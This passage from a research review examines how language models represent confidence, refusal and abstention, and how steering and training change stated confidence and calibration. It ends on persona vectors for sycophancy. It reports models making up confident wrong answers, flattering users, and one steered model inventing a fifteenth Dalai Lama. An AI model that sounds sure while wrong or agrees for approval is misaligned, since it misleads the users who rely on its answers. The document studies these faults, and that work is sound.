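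Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but the features also affected refusals in the chat version. Post-training had apparently reused an existing mechanism for recognizing names to produce refusals. But a model can recognize a name without having learned the fact in question. For example, it can have learned a lot about LeBron James and still have to guess his shoe size.

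Lindsey and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that known-entity features suppress refusals in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. That paper also tested what a refusal direction controls in Qwen3-1.7B. Pushing activations along this direction made every reply begin like a refusal, but only about a third were refusals and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to write a refusal's opening words, without changing its activations, produced the same proportion. Pushing activations the opposite way turned most refusals into made-up answers but left correct answers intact. In this model, the direction mostly controls how a reply begins and has little to do with the knowledge behind it.

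### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared internal accuracy signals with stated confidence in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem. Another asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it could solve the problem, without solving it. A joint prompt asked for both. They took activations from the end of each prompt, before the model wrote anything.

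Miao and Ungar measured accuracy on each question as the share of 50 attempts that the model got right. In the base version of Qwen, the score along a single direction correlated with accuracy at r = 0.80. A second direction predicted stated confidence even better, and the cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that models are overconfident because they fail to use the information they encode about their own accuracy.

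The low cosine is weak evidence by itself, because Ying and colleagues found cosines near 0 even between probes that ranked cases in almost the same order. Miao and Ungar's other checks are more convincing. They computed ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence, then deleted one set at a time from the activations. Deleting the accuracy directions left 96% to 99% of the probe's ability to explain stated confidence, and deleting the stated-confidence directions left 72% to 96% of its ability to explain accuracy. Deleting a quantity's own ten directions left almost none of the probe's ability to explain that quantity.

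It is less clear that the accuracy direction represents the model's knowledge of its own ability. The probe might instead detect which questions are hard, from their topic or length. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared probes on activations with prompt features and found almost no gain from activations in one test. But on two trivia benchmarks, the probe on Llama-3.2-3B beat the prompt features by 21 to 25 percentage points, and 81% of its advantage survived when the researchers tested it on a different benchmark. In Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage was several times smaller on one of those benchmarks and about half as large on the other. So at least one small model has an internal accuracy signal beyond the obvious features of the question, but the strength of this signal varies between models.

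Miao and Ungar computed each of the two directions as a difference in means, for example between questions with high and low stated confidence. The cosine between the directions reached +0.26 at layer 21 with the rating-only prompt, but it was negative with the joint prompt, reaching −0.63 at layer 15. A negative cosine means that questions the model usually got right scored lower, on average, along the stated-confidence direction than questions it usually got wrong.

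Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for confidence. But the joint prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from before the model wrote any reasoning, so the reasoning can't have caused the change. The instruction to solve the problem may have caused it, or the difference in wording may have.

Steering confirmed that a model's stated confidence can change without new knowledge. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average rating fell from 45% to 18% when Miao and Ungar subtracted the steering vector and rose to 86% when they added it. To get a wide range of ratings for computing such vectors, they had used prompts that told the model how sure to be, including one instructing it to assume it was probably wrong. The vectors may therefore partly represent compliance with those instructions.

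### Confidence in the wording of an answer

A model can also express doubt without giving a number. Ji and colleagues define the verbal uncertainty of an answer as one minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing it, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is more uncertain than "Bournemouth". They had a larger Llama model score answers for uncertainty, then computed a difference in means between questions that drew uncertain answers and questions that drew certain answers.

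The resulting directions were similar across three trivia datasets, and steering along them changed how uncertain the answers sounded in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Verbal uncertainty was only loosely correlated with semantic entropy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05 on the three datasets, so the model often sounded sure when its sampled answers disagreed.

Ji and colleagues then added the direction when semantic entropy was high and the answer sounded certain. Averaged over the three datasets, Llama's confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of replies, while refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Much of the improvement therefore came from refusing, and the direction may overlap with a refusal direction. Some of the improvement came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. On one dataset,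 random vectors cut confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the real vector cut them to 19.0%. On another, the real vector cut them from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random vectors cut them only to 35.2%.

### Uncertainty without error, and error without uncertainty

Token probability and correctness also have partly separate internal features. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted answers to multiple-choice questions by whether they were right and by how evenly the model spread its probability over the options. They compared confident right answers with uncertain right answers to isolate uncertainty, and with confident wrong answers to isolate error. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 sparse-autoencoder features were more active only with uncertainty, 255 only with error, and 102 with both.

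Suppressing an error-only feature changed accuracy by 0.03 points on average, while suppressing one of the uncertainty features lowered it by 10 points. Llama's activations therefore contain signs of confident error that its answers don't seem to depend on. However, only 7.5% of the error-only features stayed in that category when the researchers split the answers at the median level of uncertainty instead of comparing the extremes.

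Suppressing 55 of the features that tracked both uncertainty and error raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. This must have made the model badly overconfident, although Patel and colleagues present it as an improvement. With four options and an average entropy that low, the model's most probable answer had an average probability of at least 85%, but it was right only 63% of the time.

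### Stored early or built on request

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied when a model works out the confidence it states. The model might assess its answer only when asked for a rating, or it might do so as soon as the answer is complete, store the result, and retrieve it later.

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and a request to rate its confidence, in that order. A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the request after it. If steering that activation changes the rating, the model must already have stored something relevant to confidence.

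Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or the token before the answer. The researchers also swapped line-break activations between questions. Putting an activation from a high-confidence question into a low-confidence one raised the rating, and the reverse swap lowered it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings did not have these effects, so the activation carried information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

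One experiment traced how the rating information reaches the final colon by stopping that colon from attending to particular earlier tokens. Blocking attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token did. Blocking attention to the line break changed about 21%. This supports the view that the model stores the rating early rather than building it from scratch, but most ratings did not change, so the model must also have other routes. In a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no clear effect, possibly because the many tokens in between had already passed the information along.

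The stored information includes more than token probability. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer. But stated confidence was no better than average token probability at identifying correct answers (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), so the additional information it contains may have little to do with whether the answer is correct.

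### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Stated confidence could instead reflect what the model is about to do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with an option to abstain. Calibrated token probability from the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer and to abstain. In all four models tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention beyond what token probability predicted, even though it was worse at identifying right answers and its correlation with token probability was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

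Gemma 3 27B abstained on 28% of questions without steering. Steering it toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% with low-confidence steering to 53.7% with high-confidence steering, so steering mostly moved its threshold for answering.

The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a change in the model's confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for using it. The 67% figure is partly built into their measure, which counts a lower probability for the "abstain" option as higher confidence, because that probability is almost the same thing as the outcome, whether the model abstains. They also derived their steering vector by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where it barely did. The experiment shows that steering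 can control abstention, but it shows less clearly that steering works by changing the model's estimate of its chance of being right.

### Predicting commitment better than correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested more directly what stated confidence represents. In the first phase, a model answered a question and then, in a separate prompt, rated how likely its answer was to be right. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining. In the second phase, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

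Each confidence measure can then predict two things about the same answer, whether it was right and whether the model later withheld it. Kumaran calls the difference the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Kumaran tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B on two benchmarks, giving eight model-benchmark pairs. The gap for ratings on a ten-step verbal scale ranged from +0.05 to +0.26, with a median of +0.13. The median gap for calibrated token probability was +0.02. In four reasoning models tested on four benchmarks, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 pairs, with a median of +0.16. The gap persisted when Kumaran removed a warning about wrong answers from the second prompt.

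### The rival reading

A positive gap doesn't show that stated confidence represents anything beyond the chance of being right. The model might estimate that chance and abstain when the estimate is below a threshold. Suppose it is 90% confident in half its answers and 50% confident in the other half, is perfectly calibrated, and withholds all the 50% answers. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But a tenth of the 90% answers are wrong and half of the 50% answers are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.74. The gap is +0.26, equal to the largest Kumaran observed, even though this model's confidence contains only information about correctness.

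To test this reading, Kumaran used calibrated token probability as a stand-in for the evidence that an answer is right. A regression predicted stated confidence from it:

$$\text{stated confidence} = a + b \times \text{token probability} + \varepsilon$$

The residual ε is the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy report of the evidence, ε should be noise and predict neither abstention nor correctness. If stated confidence also contains readiness to commit, ε should predict abstention but not correctness. The table gives median AUROCs over the eight pairs, along with the reverse analysis.

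| What remains | Predicts correctness | Predicts abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without what token probability explains | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without what stated confidence explains | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of stated confidence that token probability does not account for predicted abstention in all eight pairs. In several pairs, the model was wrong more often when this residual was higher, which is hard to explain if the residual is evidence of correctness that token probability missed.

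However, the test doesn't rule out every version of the rival reading. It assumes that errors in stated confidence arise only when the model reports its confidence, but they could already be present in the estimate behind both the rating and the decision. For example, a model that overestimates its knowledge of football would rate its football answers too highly and commit to them too often. Its error would predict commitment but not correctness, as the residual does, even though the model was only applying a threshold to its estimate of being right. If the questions on which it is overconfident are also hard, the error would correlate with wrong answers.

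Part of a model's stated confidence influences or accompanies its decision to commit to an answer but doesn't help identify right answers. This part could reflect readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of the chance of being right. Researchers could try to tell these apart by changing the penalty for a mistake before asking for the rating. A larger penalty should make the model less ready to commit, but it doesn't change how likely the answer is to be right. In either case, a user who reads a rating of 90% as a 90% chance of being right may be misled.

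### Steering abstention in Gemma 4

Kumaran also looked inside Gemma 4 31B for its later decision on whether to abstain. At the token just after the answer, a probe predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 higher than a prediction that combined token probability with two kinds of stated confidence. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The cosine between the two probes was −0.01, but this measure has the same weakness as Miao and Ungar's cosine. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the probe for abstention reached 0.68.

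The abstention scores formed two clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of cases, close to the 15.3% of answers that the model later withheld. It therefore seems that whether the model would withhold an answer was largely determined before it had the option to do so. However, the prompt called the answer the model's "previous answer", which may have hinted that a judgment would follow.

For the steering test, Kumaran computed one vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token probability. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of between 0.35 and 0.48 in the relevant layers. To isolate what was specific to stated confidence, Kumaran removed the stated-confidence vector's component along the token-probability vector.

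The vectors came from the token after the answer, but Kumaran applied them at the last token of the abstention prompt, where the model chooses whether to abstain. On 200 new questions, steering toward low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained without steering. Steering with the part specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

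This is evidence that something associated with stated confidence, and distinct from the token-probability vector, can influence the decision. It doesn't rule out the rival reading, because a mistaken estimate of the chance of being right could have the same effect. The evidence also comes from only one model. In Gemma 3 27B, the two vectors had a cosine of about 0.80 where abstention was easiest to predict, so Kumaran did not try to steer with their separate parts.

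## Why calibration is not a single direction, and how steering can still improve it

Steering can raise or lower the confidence a model states, but improving its calibration is harder because calibration is a relation between confidence and accuracy over many answers. Steering toward doubt by a fixed amount lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so it can correct the average confidence without helping the model tell them apart. Only some of the common calibration measures detect this limitation.

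### Two ways to score confidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) credits to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. Researchers sort a model's *N* answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers *n*:

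$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

ECE depends on the number of bins. As *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out, a model that is nearly always right can also get a deceptively low ECE by giving high confidence to everything.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence *p*, written as a fraction, and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

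$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Unlike ECE, it is a proper scoring rule, as Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) note in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*. A model therefore gets its best expected score by stating its actual chance of being right.

The Brier score splits into three parts. Put all answers with the same stated confidence *p*ₖ into one group, and let *a*ₖ be the accuracy of that group and *ā* the accuracy overall. The average squared error within a group is (*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² + *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ). Averaging this over the groups and rearranging gives

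$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures how far stated confidence lies from accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is high when answers with different stated confidence also differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right overall, so changing its stated confidence has no effect on it.

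Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard. It answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly, and always states 95% confidence. Its average squared error is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.0925 on the easy questions and 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.7 × 0.95² = 0.6325 on the hard ones. Its Brier score is the average of the two, 0.3625.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
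|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% on easy, 30% on hard | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Lowering every rating to 60% brings the ECE to zero, but a user still can't tell which answers to trust. Constant ratings have an AUROC of 0.5 as predictors of correctness, while ratings of 90% and 30% have an AUROC of 0.81, even though both sets of ratings have an ECE of zero.

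### What a fixed push can change

When a model's ratings already vary, a fixed shift can't change the gap between them. Suppose the model states 95% on the easy questions and 85% on the hard ones. The best fixed shift subtracts 30 points from both, giving 65% and 55%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.3025 to 0.2125, but leaves the easy answers 25 points underconfident and the hard ones 25 points overconfident. No fixed shift can lower the score to 0.15, because the ratings are 10 points apart and the accuracies are 60 points apart. ECE is also unreliable here because it depends on the number of bins. After the shift, it is 0.25 with ten equal bins but zero with three, because both ratings then fall into the same bin.

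Calibration can also change when the questions change, even if the model stays the same. A model that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated on the mixture above, 30 points underconfident on the easy questions alone, and 30 points overconfident on the hard ones alone. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) describes calibration as a property of the model together with the joint distribution of questions and answers. A direction can represent how confident the model is, but whether that confidence matches the model's accuracy also depends on the questions.

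The strongest evidence for a fixed direction is in *Calibration Across Layers*, where Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) report a "calibration direction" in the open-weight model Phi-2. They applied the model's final output step to every layer's activations on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy leveled off around layer 26, but ECE rose until about layer 28 and then fell, so late layers were adjusting confidence after the choice of answer had mostly settled. To compute the direction, they scaled each change that the last three layers make to the activations to length 1, then averaged the changes. Adding more of this direction lowered ECE without hurting accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA.

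The direction Joshi and colleagues found may improve calibration only by lowering an overconfident model's confidence across the board. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE) and by the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, and both can improve when confidence falls uniformly. The direction also failed to carry over to Mistral and Llama-2, which is evidence against a general mechanism for calibration.

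A fixed intervention could still improve resolution, because later layers may respond to it differently on different questions. A fixed vector contains no information about whether a given answer is right, so if it helps the model separate right answers from wrong ones, the later layers must supply that information. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) reports that switching off selected attention heads improved calibration for right answers with low confidence and, by a smaller margin, for wrong answers with high confidence. This may be an example, but both groups consist of extreme cases, so a change that merely scrambled the model's confidence could also move them toward the middle.

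Reading a signal from a model's activations on each question can help when fixed steering does not. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried 29 fixed steering settings on medical questions without improving the answers, but a probe on the same model's activations helped choose which answers to withhold.

### Choosing the strength for each question

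When Miao and Ungar steered models' stated confidence, its average rose roughly in proportion to the steering strength. A strength of 0.75 adds a vector three-quarters as long as a typical activation. Vectors computed from mathematics problems also worked on trivia questions, where raising the strength from −0.75 to +0.75 increased Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence from 6% to 77%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 53% to 64%. Vectors computed from base models also shifted the confidence stated by the chat versions.

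A model's average confidence rating also depends on something besides the steering vector. Without steering, Llama's average on the trivia benchmark was 48% in one experiment and 24% in another. An average also doesn't show whether the model is more confident when it is right.

To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar therefore chose a separate strength for each question, making use of the separate directions they had found for accuracy and stated confidence:

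1. A linear probe reads the activations at the end of a prompt that asks the model to solve the problem, and predicts how often the model will succeed. A correction fitted on other questions brings these predictions into line with actual accuracy.
2. On validation questions, the researchers measure the average stated confidence at strengths from −2 to +2, which gives a curve.
3. For each new question, they look up the strength that produces the predicted confidence on average, and apply it while the model rates its confidence.

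In Llama, for example, the steering strength is about −0.5 for a prediction of 29% and about +0.5 for a prediction of 71%. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so steering does not change its answers. Steering had lowered accuracy when a single prompt asked for both a solution and a rating.

They tested the method on mathematics problems, comparing the average of 50 steered ratings with the share of 50 attempts that the model got right. Their Brier score uses this success rate for each question instead of a single right or wrong outcome. Perfect ratings score 0 on this version, but would still score 0.15 on the ordinary Brier score in the example above.

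Their figures also let us estimate how much a fixed shift could have achieved. The average squared gap between confidence and accuracy equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps. A fixed shift can remove only the average gap, which is never larger than the ECE. Even the best shift therefore leaves an average squared gap of at least the original value minus the square of the ECE.

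| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Squared error before | Least possible with a fixed shift | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.035 |

Miao and Ungar report a four- to sevenfold reduction in ECE, although the figures in the table give reductions of 3.4 to 10.6 times. In Llama and Mistral, the method clearly beat any fixed shift of the model's own ratings, so choosing the steering strength for each question did more than correct the average rating. In Qwen, nearly all of the gain could have come from a fixed shift.

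A simpler system would skip the steering and show the user the probe's prediction. The comparison leaves out this option, so we don't know whether steering adds anything. The comparison also covers only mathematics and models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

### How far this is feedback

*Physical AI* (2026) explains that, in control engineering, an open-loop controller chooses its action without measuring the outcome it controls, while a closed-loop controller uses measurements of the outcome to correct its action. The two-stage method falls between steering a trait and true feedback. It adjusts to a signal about the current question, which a fixed vector can't do, but it never checks the resulting rating. It works like a heating system that sets the boiler using an outdoor thermometer and a table of past results, with no thermometer indoors.

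Suppose the probe predicts 29% for a question on which Llama would have stated 29% without steering. The method still applies a strength of −0.5, because Llama needs that much on average, so the rating will probably end up too low. Measuring the unsteered rating first would avoid this error.

The earlier method of Ji and colleagues does include such a measurement. It sets the strength for question *x* from the gap between semantic entropy (SU, rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and the doubt that the model's wording expresses (VU):

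$$\alpha(x) = \min\{\max\{\mathrm{SU}(x) - \mathrm{VU}(x),\ 0\},\ \alpha_{\max}\}$$

The rule doesn't steer an answer that already sounds doubtful enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised expressed doubt from 0.49 to 0.61 on wrong answers and only from 0.17 to 0.20 on right ones, averaged over three datasets. Random vectors applied to the same questions at the same strengths left doubt about wrong answers at about 0.50. Steering therefore widened the gap in expressed doubt between right and wrong answers, although part of the added doubt consisted of refusals. The rule corrects only once, and it can't make an overly hesitant answer more confident.

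*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats even ordinary steering as a feedback controller, with the model's layers as time steps. The controller is meant to reduce an error defined as an expected difference between activations. This is useful for analyzing how steering at one layer affects later layers, but it doesn't measure whether a particular answer is overconfident.

### Directions for ambiguity

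Developers could steer something that ought to influence confidence, instead of steering confidence itself. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) started from the idea that a model should be less sure of its answer when a question has several readings. They paired ambiguous sentences with clear rewrites, such as "John and Anna are married" with "John and Anna are married to each other", and used 907 pairs to compute a difference-in-means vector for each of four kinds of ambiguity. They then steered at the layer where the vectors changed the model's judgments of ambiguous sentences most relative to its judgments of clear ones.

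One of their examples shows how steering toward ambiguity can lower confidence for a bad reason. When asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, the unsteered model answered 1935 with the highest confidence, 5. With the ambiguity vector added, it called the question slightly ambiguous, invented a fifteenth Dalai Lama born in 1965, and still answered 1935, but with a confidence of 4.

Across seven models with about 4 to 70 billion weights, steering improved calibration only sporadically. In Llama-3.3-70B, the ambiguity vectors beat most of 20 random directions in some settings, but not consistently across benchmarks or ways of measuring confidence. When the researchers measured confidence by token probability, the highest strength they tried worked best on all three benchmarks. At that strength, the added vector was twice as long as a typical activation. The kind of ambiguity whose vector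 worked best was different on each benchmark. If the model adjusted its confidence through one representation of ambiguity, the best kind should have varied less.

A further test is whether steering still helps after confidence is rescaled, for example by temperature scaling. When Nikas and colleagues rescaled the confidence of both the steered and unsteered models, steering kept its advantage only in Llama-3.3-70B, on a score for how useful the confidence is for decisions. In the other six models, steering apparently improved this score no more than simple rescaling could.

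Their alternative, DART, trains the model instead of steering it. It builds on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For each training question, DART minimizes

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert (I-P)(h-h_0)\big\rVert^2$$

*L*_task is the ordinary loss for answering correctly, *h*₀ and *h* are the activations before and after training, and *P* keeps only the part of a vector within the four ambiguity directions. The second term penalizes changes outside those directions. Its weight, λ, is the probability that the model gives the right answer. Training therefore mostly prevents these changes on questions that the model answers well, but on questions that it answers badly, the ordinary loss dominates and training only loosely confines changes to the ambiguity directions.

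The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a benchmark of open-ended questions, many of which are ambiguous. Smooth ECE is a version of ECE that doesn't use bins, and F1 measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

| Method | Smooth ECE | Usefulness for decisions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
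| LoRA alone | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with a random subspace | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for about 92% of DART's reduction in calibration error. The ambiguity directions reduce the error further in a way that random directions don't, so they contain something relevant to confidence. But on this benchmark they hardly changed how useful the confidence was for decisions, and the answers were slightly worse than with LoRA alone. DART also beat both LoRA and the random subspace on multiple-choice questions. Nikas and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the directions represent ambiguity itself.

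### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model directly to give a confidence that matches its accuracy. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. A right answer with stated confidence *p* earned 2*p* − *p*², and a wrong one earned −*p*². Both cases fit one formula:

$$r = y - (p-y)^2$$

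The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the answer's Brier score. If the model states confidence *p* and its chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*qp* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = *q*. The model therefore gets the most reward by being right often and stating its actual chance of being right.

ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The three-part split of the Brier score shows that the model did more than lower its average confidence. At 35.8% accuracy, the uncertainty term is 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.230, which is also the Brier score for stating 36% on every question. The trained model scored 0.064 lower, so its resolution must be at least 0.064.

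On a second evaluation, temperature scaling cut the untrained model's ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, but 69% of its wrong answers still had confidence above 50%. Training cut ECE to 0.036 and the share of wrong answers above 50% confidence to 3%. That share alone would be weak evidence of calibration, because a model that always stated 40% confidence would reduce it to zero. Supervised training on confidence labels also reduced the share, to between 7% and 9%, but lowered accuracy.

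Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the chance of being right is *q*, using the marker gives a higher expected score when 3.5*q* exceeds 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is below about 57%. The model therefore only has to learn whether *q* is below that threshold, while the reward for stated confidence trains it to estimate *q* across the whole scale.

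The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a proper answer line also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%. Among responses with an answer line, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after, so the whole accuracy gain could come from more responses finishing in the required format.

Training for stated confidence barely changed the overall arrangement of activations at the confidence number in any layer, whereas training for the marker changed the later layers. Guo and colleagues infer that the model already had a structure related to confidence, and that training improved how the model turned it into a number. This inference agrees with Miao and Ungar's explanation of overconfidence.

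### Whether conditional steering installs a disposition

One might object that calibration is a disposition, and that steering with the two-stage method gives it to a model. Whenever the accuracy signal is low, the model's stated confidence is also low, and this tendency persists across prompts for as long as the method is running.

The objection is right that the model and its controller together have a new disposition. It makes little difference that the controller sits outside the weights. Suppose a rule reads a signal along a probe direction *u* and adds a matching amount of a confidence vector *v*:

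$$h' = h + g(h \cdot u)\,v$$

If *g* is a simple curve, a small MLP can compute this rule, so a developer could build it into the model. Miao and Ungar's version would also need a way to carry over the signal from the run in which the model reads the problem in order to solve it. Guo and colleagues trained a tendency with a similar effect into the weights.

However, the rule gives the model a disposition to match its stated confidence to a signal, which produces good calibration only where the signal matches accuracy. Suppose the probe learned to predict 90% for short, familiar-looking problems, and the model is then given problems from a new subject, where it solves only half of the ones that look like this. With the same disposition as before, it will keep stating 90% and be 40 points overconfident. The disposition also doesn't lie along a single direction, because it needs one direction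 to read, another to push along, and a curve that connects them.

It may also be a narrow disposition. Miao and Ungar steered only the number a model gives when asked for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues built their abstention vectors from prompts that offered the option to abstain, on the principle that a vector should come from the context where researchers apply it. If that principle is sound, a vector for ratings may do little in other contexts. One could test this by choosing steering strengths from the accuracy signal, as in the two-stage method, and then letting the model abstain or having a user challenge its answer. If a low signal made the model more willing to abstain and to accept a valid correction, the method would have changed how the model handles uncertainty in general, not just the ratings it reports.

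## Whether the traits stay the same across conversations and training

A developer who computes a sycophancy vector may want to keep using it after further training or late in a long conversation. This works only if the direction still represents sycophancy, the model's usual score along it changes only when its behavior does, and steering by a given amount still has the same effect. Some of these conditions can hold while others fail. Fine-tuning might make a model more sycophantic by raising its score along an unchanged direction, and a developer could detect that with the vector. But it might also increase sycophancy through a different mechanism that doesn't affect the score, and a developer who monitors only the score would miss the change.

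A stable trait should also keep the same direction across topics and wordings. Results on this are mixed. Aamir and Bin Adil found similar capitulation directions across types of objection, but Ying and colleagues' truth probes mostly failed on sycophantic lies.

### From a written description to a vector

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a method for turning a plain-language description of a trait into a direction in a model's activations, called a persona vector. A language model uses the description to write pairs of opposite instructions and a set of questions that could bring out the trait. For sycophancy, one instruction might tell the model to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy, and the other to be accurate even if that means disagreeing. The model being studied answers the questions under both instructions. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers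 keep those that are coherent and clearly follow their instruction. The persona vector is the average activation over the tokens of the sycophantic answers minus the average over the tokens of the non-sycophantic ones. The same procedure gives a vector for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

A persona vector is a difference in means, so it can blend several properties. For example, instructions to be sycophantic usually call for both praise and agreement, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for the two in the models they studied.

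### Vectors from early in training

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) computed persona vectors at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. A model at that stage doesn't follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who might be sycophantic or evil, and had the model continue the text.

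The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early versions of the model, including those for sycophancy, could still steer the finished assistant, though later vectors generally steered it more strongly. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have cosines near 0, so the earliest vectors clearly resemble the final ones. But a push of length 1 along one of these early vectors moves the activation only 0.3 along the final direction and about 0.95 at right angles to it.

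Steering toward sycophancy had less effect after direct preference optimization, a post-training stage that teaches the model to favor preferred replies over rejected ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. They found broadly similar results in a second model, Apertus-8B.

But these vectors come from text about Alex, so their persistence doesn't show that the model's own readiness to flatter has stayed the same. The vectors also depend on how the model portrays a sycophant. Indirect avoidance of problems became less common in these portrayals as pretraining went on in OLMo-3, but not in Apertus.

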